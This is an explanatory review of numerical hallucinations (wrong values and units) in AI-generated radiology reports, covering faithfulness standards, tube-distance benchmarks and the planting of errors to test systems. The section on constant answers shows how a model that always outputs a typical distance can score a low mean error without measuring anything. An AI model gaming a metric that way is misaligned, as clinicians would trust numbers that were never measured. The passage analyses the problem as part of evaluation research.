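# Numerical hallucination in generated medical text: testing faithfulness by changing measurement values and units

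## What is a numerical hallucination in a medical report?

A numerical hallucination is a value or unit in machine-generated text that the source material does not support. Some researchers call this a "measurement hallucination". It matters in medicine because software now drafts documents that doctors act on, such as descriptions of X-rays and summaries of clinical notes. These documents contain sizes, distances and doses, and a language model can write a wrong number as fluently as a right one. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans, where testers change numbers and units to see how a system responds.

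A typical sentence from a chest X-ray report is "the endotracheal tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina". An endotracheal tube (ETT) is a breathing tube in the windpipe, and the carina is where the windpipe divides into the airways of the two lungs. The sentence has five parts, and each can be wrong while the others are correct.

| Part | In the sentence | A wrong version | What the error does |
|---|---|---|---|
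| Object | endotracheal tube | "The feeding tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina" | Gives the distance to a different device |
| Landmark | carina | "… 4.3 cm above the aortic arch" | Keeps the number but moves the tip |
| Quantity | distance upwards to the tip | "… 4.3 cm below the carina" | Puts the tube into one lung's airway |
| Value | 4.3 | "… 3.4 cm above the carina" | Lowers the tip by 0.9 cm |
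| Unit | cm | "… 4.3 mm above the carina" | Puts the tip almost on the carina |

All five wrong versions are grammatical, so a reader who sees only the sentence can hardly tell that it is wrong. Only the last two rows are numerical hallucinations in the strict sense. The other three still matter when checking numbers, because a correct "4.3 cm" attached to the wrong tube is a false statement.

### Reports and the models that write them

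A radiology report is a radiologist's free-text summary of what a scan shows. According to *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), best-practice guidelines ask for four parts: clinical information, technique, findings and impression. The findings record what the radiologist saw. The impression gives a summary and conclusions, and busy referring doctors often read it first. The same measurement may appear in both the findings and the impression, so a report can contradict itself.

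A report generation model writes a radiology report from a medical image. Other systems work from text alone, for example by drafting the impression from a radiologist's findings. The source is therefore the image for a report generation model, while for the other systems it is text that may itself contain mistakes.

Much of the research on chest X-rays relies on one public collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, all from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. A study is the set of images that share one report. Practising radiologists wrote the reports during routine care, dictating to a voice-recognition system while they read the images. They wrote them for colleagues, not as reference answers for software.

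### Faithful, true, or the same as the reference

A tester who calls a number "wrong" may be applying any of three standards.

Faithfulness is agreement between generated text and its source. The modern use of the term owes much to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the article, even if the span was true. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article, and an *extrinsic* one adds material from outside it. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the date was an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not contain it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations. By that rule, "43 mm"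 is faithful to a source that gives "4.3 cm", and "grew by 4 mm" is faithful to one that gives 11 mm and then 15 mm.

Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions from background knowledge if they were true and improved the summary. Medical researchers disagree about how far to allow this. *AgenticSum* (2026) treats the source document as the sole ground truth and counts any statement without explicit support in it as a hallucination, however clinically plausible. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that such rules ignore the inference that clinical reasoning requires, and so confuse inference with fabrication. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) requires each claim to be both grounded in the input and medically sound, and its list of violations includes invented numeric values and misuse of units.

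The strict rule is easier to defend for measurements than for diagnoses. A doctor can reasonably infer pneumonia from a description of the lungs, but "the tube is in satisfactory position" doesn't contain enough information for anyone to infer a distance of 4.3 cm. Background knowledge supplies only the typical distance, and reporting that as this patient's measurement is a numerical hallucination.

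Whether a value is true of the patient is a separate standard, and checking it requires a clinical reference, meaning independent evidence of the real value. In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to create this evidence for 45 reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set that mentioned an endotracheal tube without giving a distance. A radiologist marked the carina and the tube tip on the images, and the researchers computed the distance between the marks.

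The third standard is agreement with a reference report, the radiologist's own report on the same scan. It is the easiest to apply, because collections such as MIMIC-CXR already contain the reports, but agreement is easily mistaken for truth. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) examined a comparison of models on 30 MIMIC-CXR studies that used automatically extracted labels. He points out that a single "correct" in such a benchmark depends on the original report, the generating model and the software that turns text into labels, so the score can hide a disagreement at any of these layers. He declined to treat either side of the comparison as the truth about the image.

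Suppose a nodule measures 5 mm but the radiologist writes "5 cm" in the findings, an example of a unit error given by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. If a model drafts the impression from those findings and writes "5 cm nodule", the draft is faithful to its source but false. If the radiologist's own impression, which serves as the reference, repeats the slip, the draft matches it. If the reference has the correct 5 mm, the draft counts as an error even though the model copied its source exactly. A model that silently changed the figure to 5 mm would be right, but a faithfulness test would penalise it. Clinicians may well prefer that model. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts who compared summaries of headache research thought it important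 not to repeat wrong information from a source.

Errors like this occur in real reports. Wang and colleagues had two senior radiologists check 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, and 4.6% contained at least one error detectable from the text alone, even though senior staff had already routinely reviewed every report. The checkers did not see the images, so they would have missed a wrong distance that was repeated consistently through a report. The 4.6% covers errors of all kinds. Li and colleagues classified 1,170 errors from a Beijing hospital's quality records and found that 190, or 16.2%, were numerical: wrong measurements, wrong units or quantities that were inconsistent with each other. Dictation is one cause. Among 99 major errors in breast imaging reports, AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* lists only two confusions of millimetres and centimetres,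 but both came from speech recognition. The MIMIC-CXR reports were also produced with speech recognition, so a reference value taken from them is good evidence but could still be wrong.

A number can also agree with the reference report without having any support in the model's input. *MAIRA-2* (2024), which introduced the report generation model of that name, describes a case in which the radiologist reported the tube as about 3.7 cm from the carina. MAIRA-2 and a second model, Med-Gemini, both wrote 4.5 cm. Radiologists who reviewed the two texts rated them clinically equivalent, but the paper calls the 4.5 cm a hallucination because neither model had any information about the scale of the image. If the radiologist had written 4.5 cm, both models would have agreed with the reference, but their number would have been no better supported.

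### Inventing a tube and mismeasuring one

Heiman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination in X-ray reports. In an object hallucination, the model reports something that is absent, such as pneumonia in a clear lung or a tube in a patient who has none. In a measurement hallucination, the model gives an inaccurate number for something that is present. Their definition concerns accuracy, so it is closer to truth about the patient than to faithfulness, but the distinction is useful under either standard.

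An object hallucination and a numerical hallucination can occur in one sentence. If a model writes that a tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina and the patient has no tube, there is no true distance to compare with 4.3, so the size of the error is undefined. Heiman and colleagues therefore count every invented tube as an object hallucination, whether or not the model gives a distance. A tester who doesn't separate out invented tubes and averages the errors over all the distances a model wrote has to make up a "true" distance for tubes that do not exist.

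Other papers classify numerical errors differently. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into anatomical, pathological and measurement-based. The last group includes both wrong values (3.2 cm reported for a true 4.1 cm) and wrong descriptions of size, such as calling a small lesion large. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) includes invented measurement values in its definition. By contrast, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), which is about software that produces images, reserves the word for fabricated structures. It classes a pure quantification bias, in which intensities shift uniformly and nothing new appears, as an "illusion". It also notes that published definitions are inconsistent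 and sometimes contradictory. Readers therefore cannot use a hallucination rate to judge how often numbers are wrong unless they know whether the researchers counted numerical errors.

When researchers count all types of error together, invented findings tend to dominate. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of older models such as Gemini 2.0, fabricated findings appeared in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments, while the models mistook the type of scan or the body region in only 4.6%. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method for scoring reports, counts measurement errors as a separate category. Four radiologists read reports containing planted errors. Hallucinated findings made up 57% of the errors they logged, and wrong measurements made up between 2% and 6%. These shares partly reflect which errors the researchers chose to plant. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm, since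 the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinated findings as clinically insignificant. An overall error count could barely change even if every measurement in a set of reports were wrong.

### Which measurements reports contain

To find out what chest X-ray reports measure, Heiman and colleagues searched for words such as "cm", "mm" and "measure", and then had a language model extract each measured object. They sorted the results into five groups:

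- endotracheal tubes, as in the 4.3 cm example
- other tubes and catheters, such as a central line that "should be retracted 2 cm"
- lesions, such as one that measured 11 mm on an earlier scan
- pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), for instance 2.3 cm deep at the top of the lung
- everything else, including a balloon pump 2.3 cm from the top of the aortic arch

Some of these numbers were not measured on the current image. The 2 cm for the catheter is an instruction, and the 11 mm comes from a previous examination. A model given only today's X-ray has no source for the 11 mm, however well it measures.

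Endotracheal tube distances made up 78% of measurements on average across 11 report generation models, compared with 61% in the radiologists' own reports. The other four groups averaged 12.1%, 8.4%, 0.7% and 0.5% across the models. These percentages don't show whether the models wrote too many tube distances or too few other measurements. The tube sentence is the one most worth testing in this setting, but a result for it is weak evidence about lesion sizes. The reports cover only chest X-rays from one hospital, of patients who had at some point come through its emergency department. CT reports, where radiologists routinely measure nodules and masses, would give a different distribution.

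### Why a number is unlike other content

A measurement can be wrong by any amount, whereas most other statements in a report are either right or wrong, such as whether the patient has a pneumothorax and which side it is on. Two competent radiologists may measure the same tube at 4.3 cm and 4.5 cm, and it would be odd to say that one of them had hallucinated, so a tester needs to decide roughly how large a difference counts as a hallucination.

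The amount of text that changes is also a poor guide to how much the measurement changes. Changing one letter turns 4.3 cm into 4.3 mm, and dropping the decimal point turns 4.3 cm into 43 cm, each a tenfold error. But 43 mm is the same length as 4.3 cm, even though both the number and the unit are written differently. Software that compares reports by how many words they share can easily treat this harmless change as larger than a dangerous tenfold error.

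Care often depends on an action threshold, a size or distance at which the recommended care changes, so a small error can affect care when a larger one does not. For endotracheal tubes, Heiman and colleagues take 3 to 7 cm above the carina as correct placement and flag anything outside that range for repositioning. Reporting 6.9 cm for a true 3.1 cm is an error of 3.8 cm, but both values are in the range and the recommendation stays the same. If the true distance is 2.9 cm and the report gives 3.1 cm, the error is only 0.2 cm, but a tube that needs repositioning is not flagged.

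### What a changed number can test

A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to a text or image, made to see how a system responds. A unit swap changes only the unit, as in 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm. A value change replaces the number with another plausible one, as in 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm. An equivalent rewriting, such as 4.3 cm to 43 mm, is a control because a system that interprets the quantity correctly should treat both forms alike.

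The same altered number can test a generator, a scoring metric or an error detector. To test a generator, the tester changes a measurement in the findings, asks the model for an impression, and checks whether the new value appears in it. To test a scoring metric, a formula or model that grades generated reports, the tester scores a report before and after the change and checks whether the score falls. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) applies this design to medical answers in general, injecting hallucinations under clinician review and comparing the scores of the original and altered responses.

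An error detector is software that reads a finished report and flags mistakes. To test one, the tester plants a wrong value or unit and checks whether the software finds it and whether it wrongly flags 43 mm. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues evaluated detectors on real errors by radiologists, which is better evidence about daily practice. Planting errors lets the tester control the size and kind of mistake, and include mistakes too rare in hospital records to study in any number.

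## Why do models get measurements wrong, and by how much?

To report that a breathing tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina, a radiologist has to find the tube, locate its tip and the carina, measure the gap between them on the image, and convert it to centimetres, which viewing software usually does. Most report generation models have no separate component for any of these steps. They encode the image as a long list of numbers and then write the report a fragment at a time, producing "4.3 cm" by the same process as "the lungs are clear". An error at any step produces a wrong distance, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence which step failed.

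### From image to centimetres

To measure an object, a model first has to detect it. The older models that Heiman and colleagues tested often failed at this. When one of them, LLM-CXR, mentioned a breathing tube, the radiologist's report confirmed it in only 8% of cases. Newer models still make detection errors. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), nine frontier models reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of views from which the researchers had erased it. Models also miss findings that are present. According to *RadSight* (2026), models that write reports from CT scans often overlook critical findings.

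Measuring a distance also requires locating two points. Patients in intensive care often have several tubes whose shadows overlap on an X-ray, and haze can hide the carina. Radiologists working with Heiman and colleagues reviewed 20 failures of the team's own measuring software. They found that it had picked the wrong tube in 60% of them, while haze over the carina accounted for 35% and a rotated image for 5%.

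Once both points have coordinates, the rest is simple geometry. If the points lie Δx pixels apart horizontally and Δy pixels apart vertically, and each pixel covers s_x by s_y millimetres, the distance in millimetres is

√((Δx · s_x)² + (Δy · s_y)²)

The values s_x and s_y are the pixel spacing, which many image files record, but models rarely work on the image at its original size. Suppose an X-ray is 2,500 pixels wide and 3,000 pixels tall with a spacing of 0.14 mm, so it covers 35 by 42 cm. A vertical gap of 43 mm spans 307 pixels. Some models stretch every image to 896 by 896 pixels. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemma 3 and MedGemma among them. After stretching, each pixel covers 0.47 mm vertically and 0.39 mm horizontally, and the same gap spans only 92 pixels. Software that applied the original spacing of 0.14 mm would report the gap as 13 mm instead of 43 mm.

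The problem is worse for a model that receives no spacing. A gap of 92 pixels would be 3.3 cm on an X-ray that covers 32 cm from top to bottom instead of 42, and the model's input doesn't directly indicate which height the X-ray covers. The model could estimate the scale from the size of the ribs or spine, but that estimate would assume an average patient. MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini received no spacing when they both wrote 4.5 cm for the same tube.

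Reporting ratios is one way around the problem. The system in *CARE-X* (2026) compares heart width with chest width using positions as fractions of the image, so it does not need the pixel spacing. *MIRA* (2026) describes a tool that measures two line segments in pixels and returns both lengths and their ratio. Neither method can give a tube's distance in centimetres unless the image contains an object of known length.

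The loss of scale information is a sound explanation for wrong distances, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would give one model the same images with and without the pixel spacing and compare the errors.

### Writing a number one fragment at a time

Even a model that has located both landmarks must still put the distance into words. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments such as a word, a digit or a decimal point. During training, they learn to predict each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the correct token. If the radiologist wrote "4", the penalty is the same whether the model put the remaining probability on "3" or on "9", even though 3 is closer to 4.

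This kind of training can teach a model to write a typical number instead of a measured one. Suppose 4 is the most common first digit of the tube distances in the training reports, at 35%. A model that can't locate the carina minimizes its penalty by learning how often each digit appears. If it then picks the most probable token when writing a report, it writes "4" for every patient. The sentence sounds right, and the number is often close because many tubes end near that distance.

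That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from published results. Testing it would require checking whether a model's answers change between patients whose tubes sit at very different heights, which an average error does not show.

*Beyond Discrete Tokens* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a related cause, the splitting of numbers into tokens. Its model, HAD-VLM, writes ordinary words as tokens but uses a separate mechanism for measurements. This mechanism predicts the two endpoints and the length as continuous values, so a small change in the prediction makes a small change in the answer. The researchers compared HAD-VLM with a similar model that wrote its numbers as tokens, using four heart measurements in ultrasound images. HAD-VLM's mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between stated and true values, was between 1.16 and 3.05 mm, which was 21% to 38% lower than the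 other model's.

The continuous output produced only part of the gain. HAD-VLM also made 20 predictions for each measurement, checked each length against its endpoints, and reported the median. Without these steps, the reduction was about 15% to 30%.

Huang and colleagues found that adapting the image encoder to ultrasound affected the error more than how the model produced numbers did on three of the four measurements. For the width of the relaxed left ventricle, leaving out the adaptation raised the error from 2.77 to 5.07 mm, while the model that wrote numbers as tokens had an error of 3.62 mm. For the fourth measurement, the thickness of the ventricle's back wall, how the model produced numbers had the larger effect.

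In some of the same study's examples, the predicted line is almost the right length but lies in the wrong place on the image. The numerical error is small even though the model has measured the wrong thing, so checking only the number can miss the mistake.

### FactCheXcker: measuring the tube again

Heiman and colleagues supplied the missing steps after the report was finished. Their system, FactCheXcker, which they presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, takes an X-ray and a generated report and replaces the tube distance. The model that wrote the report needs no retraining. The system works in three stages:

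1. **Query.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the report and turns any mention of a breathing tube into a request, such as "measure the distance between the endotracheal tube and the carina".
2. **Code.** A language model writes a short Python program that answers the request by calling specialised tools. One tool decides whether the image contains a tube at all. Another, CarinaNet+, marks the tube tip and the carina. The program then converts pixels to centimetres with the spacing recorded for the MIMIC-CXR image, allowing for any resizing.
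3. **Update.** GPT-4o mini rewrites the sentence with the new distance, or removes it if the first tool found no tube.

The update stage also checks whether the tube is in the right place. The researchers found that GPT-4o mini could not reliably determine whether a number was above or below a threshold, so they used a fixed rule instead to check whether the distance is between 3 and 7 cm.

The researchers tested the system on reports from 11 models, all from before 2025, for the 2,288 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set. In 182 of these studies, the radiologist's report mentioned an endotracheal tube. The researchers took the true distance from that report or, for the 45 reports that gave none, from the image.

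| Model | Tubes the model mentioned | MAE before (cm) | MAE after (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFM | 5% | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| RaDialog | 70% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| MedVersa | 72% | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| MAIRA-2 | 82% | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| CheXpertPlus | 76% | 1.44 | 0.66 |
| RGRG | 84% | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| CheXagent | 36% | 1.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4V | 22% | 2.35 | 0.39 |
| LLM-CXR | 53% | 2.41 | 0.91 |
| VLCI | 12% | 3.50 | 0.98 |
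| Cvt2distilgpt2 | 53% | 3.82 | 0.89 |
| Average | 51% | 1.93 | 0.82 |

Heiman and colleagues describe the fall in average error from 1.93 to 0.82 cm as a 135% improvement, but an error can't fall by more than 100%. They got 135% by dividing the change by the new error: (1.93 − 0.82) ÷ 0.82 = 1.35. The usual method divides by the old error, and (1.93 − 0.82) ÷ 1.93 gives a reduction of about 58%. Their method also understates the change for RadFM, the one model that got worse. Its error rose by 60%, from 0.65 to 1.04 cm, but the published figure is −38%.

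RadFM got worse because FactCheXcker is only as accurate as its tools. CarinaNet+, which supplies the measurements, has an MAE of 0.94 cm on the MIMIC-CXR test set, with a worst error of 12.15 cm. The corrected reports contain its measurements whichever model wrote them, so the right-hand column of the table mostly shows CarinaNet+'s error on the tubes mentioned in each model's reports. RadFM's error was already below 0.94 cm before correction, so it had little to gain. That low error is weak evidence of skill, though, because RadFM's reports mentioned only 5% of the tubes, which amounts to at most about ten reports.

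An error of nearly 1 cm can also put the measurement for a misplaced tube in the 3 to 7 cm range, and the updated report will then describe the tube's position as correct.

#### Missing distances and very large errors

All these averages depend on how the researchers scored missing distances, which they describe inconsistently. In the methods they set a missing distance to 0 cm, so a report that gives no distance for a tube at 4.3 cm has an error of 4.3 cm. In the results they compare only reports in which both the model and the radiologist mention the tube. They must have applied this restriction, because RadFM missed 95% of the tubes and would otherwise have an average error of several centimetres.

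GPT-4V's figures suggest that the averages cover even fewer reports than that. (The version tested was GPT-4o from May 2024.) After correction, 22.5% of its distances were still wrong by more than 1.5 cm. Those errors alone would push the mean squared error above 0.5, but the published value is 0.16. The failure rate and the average error therefore can't describe the same set of reports, and the low average error of 0.39 cm may come from very few reports.

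If the averages do include zeros for reports that mention a tube without a distance, some of the improvement comes from adding missing distances rather than correcting wrong ones. Adding them is still useful to a doctor.

Some errors are much larger than the averages suggest. A model's largest single error must be at least its mean squared error divided by its MAE. For Cvt2distilgpt2, this is 101.58 ÷ 3.82, or more than 26 cm, which is longer than the windpipe. A misplaced decimal point, such as 43 cm for 4.3 cm, could produce an error this large, but the plots of individual errors stop at 10 cm, so the cause can't be determined from them.

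#### Invented and omitted tubes

FactCheXcker removes some invented tubes, raising the average share of reported tubes that also appear in the radiologists' reports from 49% to 65%. It doesn't add tubes that a model failed to mention, because its query stage starts from the text of the report. A hospital could run the tools on every X-ray instead, which would miss fewer tubes but report more that aren't there. When Heiman and colleagues tried this, every model's share became 57%, because the detection tool finds 99% of tubes but only 57% of those it reports appear in the radiologist's report.

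### How a constant answer can earn a low error

A model can have a low MAE without measuring anything. The eight distances below are invented. One model outputs "4 cm" regardless of the image. The other uses the image but is off by 1.2 cm every time.

| True distance (cm) | Needs repositioning? | Error of "4 cm" (cm) | Measuring model's answer (cm) | Its error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | yes | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
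| 3.3 | no | 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 | no | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 3.9 | no | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.3 | no | 0.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 4.4 | no | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 5.0 | no | 1.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 7.3 | yes | 3.3 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| **Average** | | **1.0** | | **1.2** |

The constant answer has a lower MAE than the measuring model, 1.0 cm against 1.2 cm, because most tubes sit near the middle of the range. But it misses both of the tubes that need repositioning, while the measuring model's answers fall on the correct side of the 3 to 7 cm limits in all eight cases. The best constant for MAE is always the median of the true values, which a model can estimate from the training reports alone.

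The placement results from Heiman and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Before correction, 85% of the tubes that CheXagent described as correctly placed really were. But its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correctly placed tubes that a model recognises and the share of misplaced ones, was 0.50, the same as for a constant answer. CheXagent recognised all of the correctly placed tubes and none of the misplaced ones, partly because the researchers counted a tube's position as correct if a report mentioned the tube but gave no position or distance. Seven of the 11 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 or less.

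After correction, the lowest balanced accuracy was 0.64. This is better evidence for FactCheXcker than the fall in MAE, because a tool that always returned the typical distance could not have reached that accuracy.

Another safeguard is R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always answering the mean. A perfect model scores 1, and always answering the mean scores 0. In the heart measurements by Huang and colleagues, the token-writing model scored 0.25 for the thickness of the wall between the ventricles, only modestly better than answering the mean. For the back wall it scored −12.55, even though its MAE was just 1.86 mm, because a few wildly wrong answers made up most of the squared error. HAD-VLM scored 0.56 and 0.55 on the same two measurements.

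Huang and colleagues also measured the length of the top edge of neck vertebrae on X-rays, in pixels because the images had no reliable scale. The true lengths averaged 170 pixels, with a standard deviation of 30. If they follow a bell curve, answering 170 every time would miss by about 24 pixels on average. The token-writing model missed by 11.4 pixels and HAD-VLM by 6.7, so both were clearly using the image.

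### MedVision: measuring with the scale supplied

MedVision tests models that do receive the physical scale. Yao and colleagues combined 22 public collections of CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound and PET images, using only images whose files record the spacing. They derived the correct answers from existing annotations. For a tumour, software fitted an ellipse to the marked outline and measured its long and short axes. For distances and angles, it used landmarks that people had marked on side-view X-rays of the head and on MRI scans of fetal brains.

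Each question names the target, so the model doesn't have to detect whether a lesion is present. It also gives the image size and pixel spacing, adjusted for how that model resizes images, and tells the model to locate the points and then apply the distance formula. Measuring is much easier under these conditions than when generating a report.

Yao and colleagues tested 17 general and medical models whose weights anyone can download, including some released in 2026. On 2,000 lesions, only Gemma 4 had an average relative error below 100%, at 73%. The other 16 did worse than a model that answered "0 mm" every time, which would score exactly 100%. On angles, all 17 exceeded 100%, although small angles inflate relative errors.

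Some answers were physically impossible. InternVL3's median estimate of tumour length was 5.59 metres, while the true median was 38 mm. Supplying the pixel spacing therefore isn't enough if the model can't use it.

A few such answers can dominate an average, so Yao and colleagues also report the share of answers within 10% of the true value. On distances, a medical model called Lingshu had an MAE of 199 mm, eleven times that of the best untrained model, MiniMax-M3. But Lingshu came within 10% on 21% of questions, almost the same as MiniMax-M3's 22%, so its higher MAE came from much larger errors on the other questions.

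#### Before and after fine-tuning

The researchers then trained their own model, MedVision-V0, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters. The first stage used 121,000 worked answers with the true coordinates at each step. In the second stage, the model produced its own answers and received a reward that shrank as its error grew. For measurements, the reward depended on the accuracy of the intermediate points as well as the final number, which discouraged lucky guesses.

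The table gives each model's MAE, followed by the share of its answers within 10% of the true value.

| Task | Best untrained model | Qwen2.5-VL before training | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | 21.7 mm, 17% (Gemma 4) | 2,897 mm, 1% | 11.3 mm, 21% | 10.5 mm, 24% |
| Distance | 18.0 mm, 22% (MiniMax-M3) | 63,604 mm, 1% | 4.2 mm, 78% | 3.6 mm, 81% |
| Angle | 17.9°, 9% (MiniMax-M3) | 48.0°, 2% | 5.8°, 49% | 4.7°, 52% |

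MiniMax-M3's angle result covers only the 49% of questions for which it gave a usable answer.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first stage, which is ordinary token-by-token training. This limits how much of the error we can attribute to the training method. A model can learn to measure fairly well even if its loss ignores how close a wrong number is to the right one, provided the training text gives the coordinates of the points being measured. Reports such as those in MIMIC-CXR give the distance between the points but not their coordinates.

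Other models also improved. The first stage alone cut Gemma 4's lesion error from 21.7 to 10.5 mm and the distance error of MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version from 6,239 to 5.2 mm. The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. MedVision-V0's relative error on lesions rose from 26% to 36% on scans sliced in a direction absent from its training, and to 35% on kinds of tumour it had not been trained on.

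#### Which step still fails

Yao and colleagues separated MedVision-V0's mistakes in locating points from its mistakes in arithmetic. Its points were off by an average of 1.5% of the image's diagonal for distances and 6.0% for lesions. Lesions are harder because their edges are irregular, whereas a landmark on the skull looks much the same in every patient. The model's arithmetic was close to correct for lengths but poor for angles, where its results differed by an average of 26% from the same formula run in Python.

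They then trained a version that passed its calculations to a software tool, which eliminated the arithmetic errors. The relative error for angles fell from 52% to 47%, but it stayed at 26% for lesions and went from 6.4% to 6.7% for distances. This is the most direct test of a cause in any of these studies, and it suggests that the problem is perception, with the model putting the points in the wrong places. The result applies to a model that had already learned the method. Untrained models, which can report a tumour several metres long, clearly have other problems too.

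A comparison with BiomedParse, a specialist model that outlines structures in medical images, supports the same reading. Yao and colleagues fitted ellipses to its outlines to measure the lesions. MedVision-V0 had the lower MAE, 10.5 mm against 16.5 mm, and they conclude that it substantially outperforms BiomedParse. But BiomedParse came within 10% of the true size on 36% of all lesions, compared with 24% for MedVision-V0, even though it produced a usable answer for only 66% of them. BiomedParse was often more precise when it found the lesion, but MedVision-V0 was better at avoiding large errors.

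Yao and colleagues also tested whether the errors would change a clinical category. They sorted kidney tumours by the 40, 70 and 100 mm size limits that doctors use for staging. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, MedVision-V0 scored 0.73 and no untrained model exceeded 0.36. InternVL3 put 99% of tumours in the largest category, which should have held 7%. The researchers warn that even MedVision-V0 is far from accurate enough for clinical use.

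### Tube distances in late 2026

*DiCT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) mainly tests models on the measurement that FactCheXcker corrects, the distance from the tip of an airway tube to the carina. Of its 244 questions about real X-rays, 223 ask for this distance. The questions come from ReXVQA, an existing multiple-choice benchmark, but Lu and colleagues removed the answer options so that models had to produce a length in millimetres.

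Without further training, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave usable answers to only 145 of 244 questions, with an MAE of 24.9 mm on those answers. Hulu-4B, a medical model of the same size, answered every question with an MAE of 15.6 mm. After several kinds of training, the best versions of both models reached 13 to 14 mm. An error of that size could make a tube in the middle of the 3 to 7 cm range appear to be almost at its edge. CarinaNet+, the older specialist tool in FactCheXcker, had an MAE of 9.4 mm on a different set of X-rays.

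The study tested whether an X-ray model could learn about depth from a second model, the teacher, which is given the patient's CT scan. This helped the models identify abnormalities but made little difference to measurement. On the ReXVQA questions, Qwen3-VL's mean absolute error was 14.1 mm with the CT teacher and 14.4 mm with ordinary training on X-rays. Hulu-4B's error was 13.8 mm with the teacher and 13.4 mm with ordinary training.

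Missing depth may not be the main obstacle. In a separate test on 1,002 measurement questions, the teacher model had an MAE of 8.5 mm when it was given the full CT scan and 9.9 mm when it was given only flat images computed from the scan to resemble X-rays.

The final stage of training, which used real X-rays and rewarded answers for being close, did reduce the error. For a true length of m millimetres, the reward is exp(−error ÷ max(5, 0.2m)). For a tube at 43 mm, an answer of 40 mm earns 0.71 and an answer of 58 mm earns 0.17. This stage cut Qwen3-VL's MAE from 18.4 to 14.1 mm and Hulu-4B's from 16.7 to 13.8 mm.

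Unlike the token penalty, this reward takes nearness into account, but it does not rule out the constant answer. A model that can't detect the carina would also get more reward, and a lower MAE, by moving its answers towards the typical distance. Lu and colleagues do not report how a constant would have scored on the 244 questions, so the improvement could reflect better measuring, better guessing or both.

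These were all small models with downloadable weights. The largest commercial models, such as those in the erased-lesion test, may measure better, so 14 mm is not an estimate of their error.

Some developers no longer rely on the language model to take measurements. *ClinFusion* (2026), which presents a medical system for several kinds of scan, cautions that models of this type can be unreliable on tasks that need exact boundaries and stable measurements. The system therefore passes these tasks to specialist software, including a tool that outlines lesions on CT and returns their sizes. When Lu and colleagues tested a fine-tuned ClinFusion model that answered directly from the X-ray, its mean absolute error was 14.5 mm.

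## How are unit swaps and plausible value changes made?

Mistakes in real reports are hard to use as tests because they rarely come with a record of the correct value. Radiologists can judge the reports, as six did for the 200 pairs in the ReXVal collection, but *ReEvalMed* (2025) objects that ReXVal gives only their error counts, without the reasons behind them. Many testers therefore start from a report they assume is correct and insert the error themselves.

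In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale by having GPT-4o insert errors into chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. In 2025 they released altered versions of most of the MIMIC-CXR reports as a public dataset, ReXErr-v1, which other researchers now use to test their systems.

### How ReXErr chooses an error

Three radiologists helped the team to settle on 12 types of error. The team also drew on reports from a leading report generation model in which radiologists had marked the mistakes. The 12 types form three groups:

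- **Content:** an invented device, an invented finding, or a real finding rewritten as absent
- **Language:** a repeated sentence, a contradiction, a typing error, or a word replaced by one that sounds the same
- **Details already in the report:** a changed device name, device position, severity, location or measurement

Each report gets one error type from each group. The choice is random for content and language, but for details it depends on what the report contains. Software searches the text for keywords and tags the report if it mentions a device, a measurement, a location or a severity. Only a report with the measurement tag can get a measurement error, so GPT-4o shouldn't be asked to change a measurement in a report that has none.

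Few chest X-ray reports contain measurements, and a purely random choice would produce few measurement errors. Rao and colleagues compensate by giving each tag t a weight that is the inverse of its frequency f(t), the share of reports that have the tag:

w(t) = 1 ÷ f(t)

The probability of choosing a particular error type with tag t is then

P = w(t) ÷ Σ [w(u) × E(u)]

The sum covers every tag u in the report, and E(u) is the number of error types for that tag. The device tag has two error types (name and position), and every other tag has one.

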